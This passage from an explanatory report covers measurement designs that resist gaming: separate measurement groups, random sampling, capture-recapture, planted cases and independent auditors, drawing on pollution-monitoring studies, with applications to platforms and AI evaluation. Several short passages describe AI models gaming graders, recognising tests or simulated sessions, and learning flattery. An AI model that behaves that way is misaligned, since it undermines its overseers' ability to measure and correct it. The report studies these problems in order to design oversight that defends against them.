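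They therefore tried to reproduce the whole working environment, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A second model generated the response to each command, with access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only versions of network services. A third model compared a real session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, about the rate expected from guessing.

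The result is promising, but the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulation against this type of judge, GPT-5.4, and a stronger model might still see the difference. GPT-6 Astra's frequent remarks about fabricated results in the UK AISI's challenges are a reason for caution. The approach also requires copies of private code and access to internal services, which few outside evaluators have.

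### Measures that never enter training

A developer can also keep some measures out of training. If failures fall from 10% to 1% on the cases used in training but only from 10% to 6% on a separate, secret set, most of the apparent improvement hasn't carried over to new cases.

The UK AISI's 100 challenges worked this way for Mythos 5, since the institute wrote them in response to what that model had done. They may not stay useful for long. Training later models on similar situations would be a sensible way to prevent another incident, but a low score on the challenges would then be weaker evidence of how those models behave elsewhere.

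Keeping a test secret mainly protects against models being trained too closely on it. A reward-seeking model can still do well on a secret honesty test if it can tell that the test rewards honesty, and an evaluation-aware model may recognise a secret test as easily as a public one. The experiment on o3 is more useful for detecting reward-seeking, because it changes what the model expects the grader to reward and measures whether its behaviour changes to match. It requires two extra rounds of training for each comparison, and it works only on subjects where the invented documents change the model's expectations.

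A measure can also be useful for finding problems but harmful as a training goal. OpenAI says it searches users' reactions for signs of misbehaviour but doesn't treat their mood as a target. Rewarding the model for keeping users happy would probably produce more flattery, and the conversations in which the flattery did harm would no longer stand out.

Even a measure that is not used in training can influence which model a company releases. Suppose a developer trains ten versions that all fail 4% of the time, tests each on 1,000 secret cases, and releases the one with the lowest measured failure rate. On average, that rate will be about 3%, purely by luck. To get an unbiased estimate of that version's failure rate, the developer would need a second secret set that it had not used to make the choice.

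## Measurement designs that make gaming harder

A second secret test set guards against lucky results and models that have learned the first test. It does little to restrain the people who run the measurement, who can still choose the labeller, the sample and the date. Much of the best evidence on how to limit these choices comes from pollution control, where researchers can compare a reported figure with a second measurement of the same air or water. Safety teams have no such second measurement, so the lessons apply only in part.

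### Giving measurement to a separate group

If the team that removes posts also measures prevalence, it can use its own classifier's decisions as labels and never count the posts the classifier misses. It can also choose the more lenient of two acceptable labeling prompts. If a separate group with its own labels and manager measures prevalence instead, the team can't make either choice.

Chinese cities once had similar control over their own air quality figures. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) found that when China automated the monitoring, reported concentrations of PM10, a type of particulate pollution, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. Cities automated on different days, so a sudden worsening of the air is unlikely to explain the rise, and the old figures were probably too low.

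Dobi and colleagues describe how Pinterest separates measurement from enforcement in its software. The labels it uses to measure prevalence trigger no action against posts or users, and the labeller is independent of the models that enforce the rules. But the enforcement models supply the risk scores that guide the sampling, so when Pinterest updates those scores, it computes prevalence with both the old and new versions and checks that the results agree.

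Separating measurement from enforcement requires a second set of labels that the company can't use directly for removals. If the separation is strict, the measurement group will also sometimes confirm that a popular post breaks the rules and leave it up. Pinterest reduces this problem by studying popular violations that recur in its daily samples and telling its enforcement teams about new kinds of threat.

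Even when the two groups are separate, an executive who manages both can narrow the policy, cut the measurement budget or decide not to publish the figure.

In an AI company, the equivalent is to measure failures with a grader that isn't used in training. If the same grader does both jobs, the model may learn to fail in ways the grader misses, and the measured failure rate will then fall because failures go undetected. A different grader should help, but nobody has tested how much. Two graders built from similar language models may well miss the same failures.

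### A fixed plan with unpredictable draws

People can still outmanoeuvre a separate group if they know when it will measure. To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency lets many sites measure particulate pollution on only one day in six, and it publishes the calendar a year ahead. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution on the other five days.

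The air around these sites was 1.6% cleaner on monitored days. The gap was more than 7% in counties where recent pollution was close to the legal limit, and almost zero where the air had recently been good. Sites that measured every day showed no gap, and at the others it disappeared after the monitor was retired. On monitored days, local governments were also 10% more likely to issue warnings asking residents to pollute less, so some of them were probably helping to influence the readings.

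Daily measurement would remove the opportunity to exploit unmeasured days, but it costs about $41,000 per site each year, compared with $21,000 for measuring one day in six. Random dates would make unmeasured days much harder to exploit, but the agency chose a regular cycle partly because a random one is harder to administer.

A safety team that knew its measurement days could demote borderline posts more aggressively on those days. Pinterest avoids this by measuring daily and choosing posts at random. Its software gives each post j a random number U_j between 0 and 1 and computes

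key_j = −log(U_j) / w_j

where w_j is the sampling weight, roughly views times risk score. It keeps the posts with the smallest keys. A heavily weighted post is likelier to get a small key, but nobody can know the selection in advance. The small constant in the weight, described earlier, gives even the safest-looking posts some chance, so a team can't hide violations by lowering their risk scores.

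The team should also fix the rest of the plan before the period starts, including the sample size, the policy version, the labeller and the rules for discarding data. Otherwise it could draw several samples and publish only the lowest result. On the invented platform, the stratified sample of 10,000 views had a margin of error of 0.033 percentage points around a prevalence of 0.10%. If the team drew four of these samples and published the lowest result, it would report about 0.083% on average, an apparent improvement of 17% with no change in actual prevalence. Lodging the plan with an outsider takes almost no effort and makes this easy to catch.

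Even a well-designed measurement plan can be gamed if someone can switch off the instrument. Mu, Rubin and Zou's *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* looked for American air monitors that tended to stop working when local governments expected bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. Among more than 1,300 monitors, the paper found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. A September 2025 report from the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general, covered by Oil & Gas Watch, found that soot rose by about 9% when sites that measure every third day were offline. The inspector general said this did not indicate malicious behaviour at any particular site. A company should therefore publish the share of its sample that is missing and check whether the gaps fall on bad days.

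For a chatbot, the company can sample conversations after they have ended. The model therefore can't tailor its behaviour to the sampled conversations, as it could to a test it detected.

Outside evaluators are in a weaker position, more like the one-day-in-six monitors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that they seldom get access more than a few weeks before a launch. Some providers update a model during the evaluation, or switch to a weaker version without notice when their servers are overloaded, so the evaluator may describe a model that customers never use. The natural remedy would be to repeat the tests on random dates after launch, through ordinary customer accounts. This is untested as a defence against gaming, and the model could still recognise the tests.

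### Metrics that check one another

Random sampling doesn't help if a team improves its metric by doing the wrong work. A company can make this harder by judging the team on several metrics that respond to different things.

One candidate is a severity-weighted rate, which multiplies each violating view by a weight for the harm it does:

severity-weighted rate = Σ (C_j × Y_j × h_j) / Σ C_j

C_j and Y_j are the views and the violation label from the prevalence formula, and h_j is the severity of post j. Suppose the 500 obscure posts in step (a) on the invented platform are advertisements from human traffickers, each with a severity of 100. Every other violation, including the ten viral insults in step (b) and the 300 posts that the new wording permits in step (c), has a severity of 1.

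The table also assumes that the better classifier in step (a) makes mistakes at the rate Meta reports for Facebook, so it removes the 500 advertisements and, by mistake, 49 other posts. For perceived reach, the table assumes that a million users see 100 posts each, that views of violating posts are spread randomly among them, and that they remember every post they saw that day that broke the original rules.

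| | Prevalence | Precision | Perceived reach in one day | Severity-weighted rate, per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The day as it was | 0.10% | 100% | 9.5% | 3.5 |
| (a) Remove 500 obscure posts | 0.0975% | 92% | 9.3% | 1.0 |
| (b) Demote ten viral posts | 0.04% | 100% | 3.9% | 2.9 |
| (c) Reword the policy | 0.07% | 100% | 9.5% | 3.2 |

Prevalence and perceived reach favour the demotion, while the severity-weighted rate favours removing the advertisements. None of the steps improves precision, and (a) lowers it. Rewording the policy improves two of the four metrics and worsens none, so a rule that no other metric may get worse would allow it. Requiring perceived reach to fall along with prevalence would rule it out.

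A drop in precision can also reveal a rewording, but it doesn't here because the new wording permits none of the 50 removed posts. If it had permitted ten of them, and the team had kept enforcing the old rule, precision would have dropped to 80%. Labelling the same sample under both wordings is still the more direct check.

A second metric can also show how far to trust the first, as the surveys of English emergency patients did. At Pinterest, prevalence is only weakly correlated with the number of user reports that reviewers confirm, so one figure can't replace the other.

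Surveys need more respondents to detect smaller effects, so they cost more. In this example, about 1,000 respondents in each survey, before and after, would be enough to detect the effect of the demotion. Detecting the effect of step (a) would take about 125,000 in each.

Someone also has to choose the severity weights, and that choice can decide how projects rank. Removing the traffickers' advertisements scores higher than demoting the insults only if the advertisements' weight is above 24. A team that sets its own weights can therefore make its preferred project look best, so someone else should set them before the period starts. No set of weights helps with harms that nobody samples, such as those in private messages that a platform leaves out of its sample.

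For chatbots, a company could pair the rate of bad responses in risky conversations with a check on ordinary ones, as OpenAI did in May 2026 when it tested its safety summaries. It could also survey users on whether a conversation left them worse off. The survey is less certain to help, since users tend to like replies that flatter them.

### Estimating what nobody found

All the metrics in the table require someone to sample and label posts or to question users. *Capture-recapture* is a cheaper way to estimate how many violations a company missed. Ecologists use it to count fish by marking some, releasing them, catching a second batch and checking how many are already marked.

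In place of two catches, a company can use two detectors that work independently. Say that one finds 400 violations, the other finds 300, and 120 are on both lists. The second detector found 120 of the first one's 400, or 30%. If it also finds 30% of all violations, then its 300 are 30% of the total, which must be about 1,000. In general,

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that the detectors found and m is the number they have in common. Together they found 400 + 300 − 120 = 580 different violations, so about 420 are missing. The margin of error on the total is about 115.

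Reviewers have to confirm only the items on the two lists, whereas a random sample of the hypothetical platform's remaining posts would require roughly a million labels.

The formula assumes that the detectors find violations independently. Suppose there are 1,000 violations, but 400 are in a language that neither detector can process. The detectors again find 400 and 300, all among the other 600, and the overlap is now about 200. The formula gives 400 × 300 / 200 = 600. Since the detectors found 500 different violations between them, the company believes it missed 100, but it missed 500.

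Shared blind spots always push the estimate down, which makes the team look better. A team could cause the problem itself by training the second detector on the first one's decisions. If that raised the overlap from 120 to 240, the estimated total would halve to 500, even though the two detectors together would have found fewer distinct violations. Detectors that specialise in different things, such as images and text, overlap too little and make the estimate too high.

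OpenAI's comparison of its internal monitor with employees' reports has the same weakness. The monitor flagged every case that employees reported, so m equals n₂, N equals n₁, and the formula would give an estimate of zero cases missed by the monitor.

*Planted cases* are a good check on this. The evaluator adds known violations and counts how many the system catches. If it catches 130 of 200, its takedown rate for such cases is about 65%, give or take 7 points. Planting a hundred violations in the language the system can't read would expose that blind spot.

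In 2025, a Reuters reporter bought fraudulent investment advertisements that were effectively planted cases, but real users saw them. A company can avoid exposing users by adding planted cases to the moderators' queue or to a copy of the logs. The test works only if the staff don't know which cases are planted, and the result holds only for cases like those the evaluator thought of.

To test its monitor, an AI company could hide records of known misbehaviour among the logs the monitor reads. This takes few resources and exposes no users to harm, but the monitor is often a language model too, and it might be more alert when a record looks artificial. Lightly edited records of real incidents would probably be harder to recognise as planted than invented ones. No one has tested how well either works.

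### The Gujarat audit experiment

All these designs work better if an outside auditor checks that the company follows them. Whether the auditor reports truthfully depends on who hires it, and the strongest evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

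Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative on 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four parts:

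- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically within two weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

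The researchers also ran secret repeat checks at some of the other plants, to see how honest auditors were under the old system. For particulates from boiler chimneys, auditors there reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit. In the repeat checks, 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

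Under the new system, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors. Some false reporting remained under the new system. Auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, while the repeat checks found 14% there.

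Six months after the last audits, the plants' average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. The drop was clear for water pollution but not for air pollution. Some of the drop depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 0.5% or 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations.

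The dirtiest plants improved most, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues connect this to the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The regulator did impose such penalties, and about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the experiment. Honest audits might achieve much less where a regulator rarely acts on them.

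The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus worked, but the researchers didn't randomise that change. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because a plant could still bribe an assigned auditor if there were no repeat checks, and an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency if assignment weren't random.

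In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state. Software now matches auditors with plants, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can influence the choice.

### Winning over an assigned auditor

China tried something similar with its air quality stations and ran into a problem that the Gujarat experiment was too short to reveal. Automation had not ended the tampering, because cities still operated the stations. Officials sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government therefore handed the stations to six private firms that it selected and paid.

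The cities could not dismiss these firms, but they could offer them other work. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that the chance that a city had given its assigned firm a separate contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough to be promoted, and promotion depended partly on air quality. After such contracts, the stations reported cleaner air, but satellites detected no change. The cities also took less action against polluters near the stations.

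By a rough calculation, this undid 65 to 130% of the reform's benefit in the affected cities. The obvious remedy is to ban auditors from selling anything else to the organisations they audit. Fisman and colleagues suggest that China didn't do this because firms might then not have bid for the monitoring work.

### What Ernst & Young examined at Meta

Ernst & Young's 2022 examination of Meta's figures, described earlier, covered Meta's controls and calculations but not its reviewers' decisions. Meta itself defined the metrics and set the criteria.

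One of those controls is to compute each metric at least twice, once in the measurement system and once with separate scripts, and to investigate any difference above 0.1%. Meta also says it restricts who can change the systems and checks that data stay consistent as they move between them. These controls help protect against bugs and against employees editing figures. But if reviewers wrongly label violating posts as harmless, both calculations will produce the same wrong number.

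Ernst & Young warns in its opinion, printed in Meta's report, that different acceptable measurement techniques can give materially different results. An audit of this kind in Gujarat would have confirmed that a plant's readings were copied and averaged correctly, but nobody would have taken a new sample from the chimney.

A regulator could apply the Gujarat design to a platform by assigning a measurement firm at random, paying it from a levy on all platforms and having someone else relabel a fifth of its sample. Relabelling would be less objective than repeating a water pollution reading, though, because deciding whether a joke is hateful takes judgement. If a firm's pay depended on agreement with the second labeller, it might learn to predict that person's opinions instead of applying the policy. Using several independent relabellers would reduce that risk but cost more.

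### Auditing AI companies

Brundage and colleagues propose auditing leading AI companies as whole organisations, including the systems they use only internally. They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out material deception, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice.

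As of January 2026, outside evaluators mostly worked under private contracts, and developers had considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of evaluations. An evaluator that wants access to the next model has a reason to soften its criticism. Most evaluators could only send a model inputs and read the outputs. To relabel a sample of real conversations, they would need much deeper access, along with protections for users' privacy.

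Random assignment would be harder for AI safety evaluators than it was in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms did interchangeable work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide specialised in evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI, and their organisations concentrate on different risks. A random draw could send biologists to investigate deception. Regulators could instead draw from a separate pool for each risk, but some pools might contain only one or two organisations.

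Who pays the evaluator may be easier to change. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulator-run funds and industry-wide levies as alternatives to payment by the developer. They don't yet recommend any of these options, because there is little evidence on how well they work. The Chinese experience suggests looking beyond the audit fee, since a developer could also offer an evaluator consulting work or a large research contract.

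### What the law requires

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). The detailed rules define the auditor as an organisation that the platform "has contracted" (Eurlexa), and the platform should write the conditions for the auditor's independence into the contract (EUR-Lex). This is close to the system that failed in Gujarat, although these auditors are larger and more visible, and may have more to lose from a scandal.

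The European Commission's *harmonised transparency reporting rules under digital services act now effect* (2025) does not include prevalence in its list of what the platforms' transparency reports must contain.

The EU has a voluntary code of practice that helps AI developers who sign it show that they comply with its AI Act. Brundage and colleagues note that the code requires these developers to get independent external evaluations, including after release, if they can find qualified evaluators. Meta and the Chinese companies had not signed it by January 2026.

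Under the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, the European Commission may also appoint its own outside experts to examine a company. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom appoint a "skilled person" to report on a service, at the service's expense. These powers come closest to the Gujarat design, but regulators use them case by case rather than every year.

The British act also comes closest to requiring companies to report prevalence. Ofcom can order the services in its top categories to report how common illegal content is and how many users have encountered it. The act lets Ofcom decide whether to request these figures and how companies should measure them.

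American states require less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, takes a similar approach. New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act of 2024 requires social platforms to report figures on posts they flagged and acted on. California had a similar law but dropped its central reporting requirements in 2025 to settle a lawsuit from X.

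| Law, as enacted | Covers | Prevalence estimate | Auditor the company doesn't choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms | Not required | Possible in individual cases |
| EU AI Act | AI developers | Not required | Possible in individual cases |
| UK Online Safety Act | Platforms | If Ofcom asks for one | Possible in individual cases |
| California, 2025 | AI developers | Not required | Not required |
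| New York, 2024 and 2025 | Platforms and AI developers | Not required | Not required |

Companies that publish prevalence figures today mostly do so by choice and can usually stop. A law requiring publication would remove that choice, but it would also turn the figure into a target backed by fines. If the company still controlled the policy, the labels and the choice of auditor, it would have more reason to game the figure than it does now.
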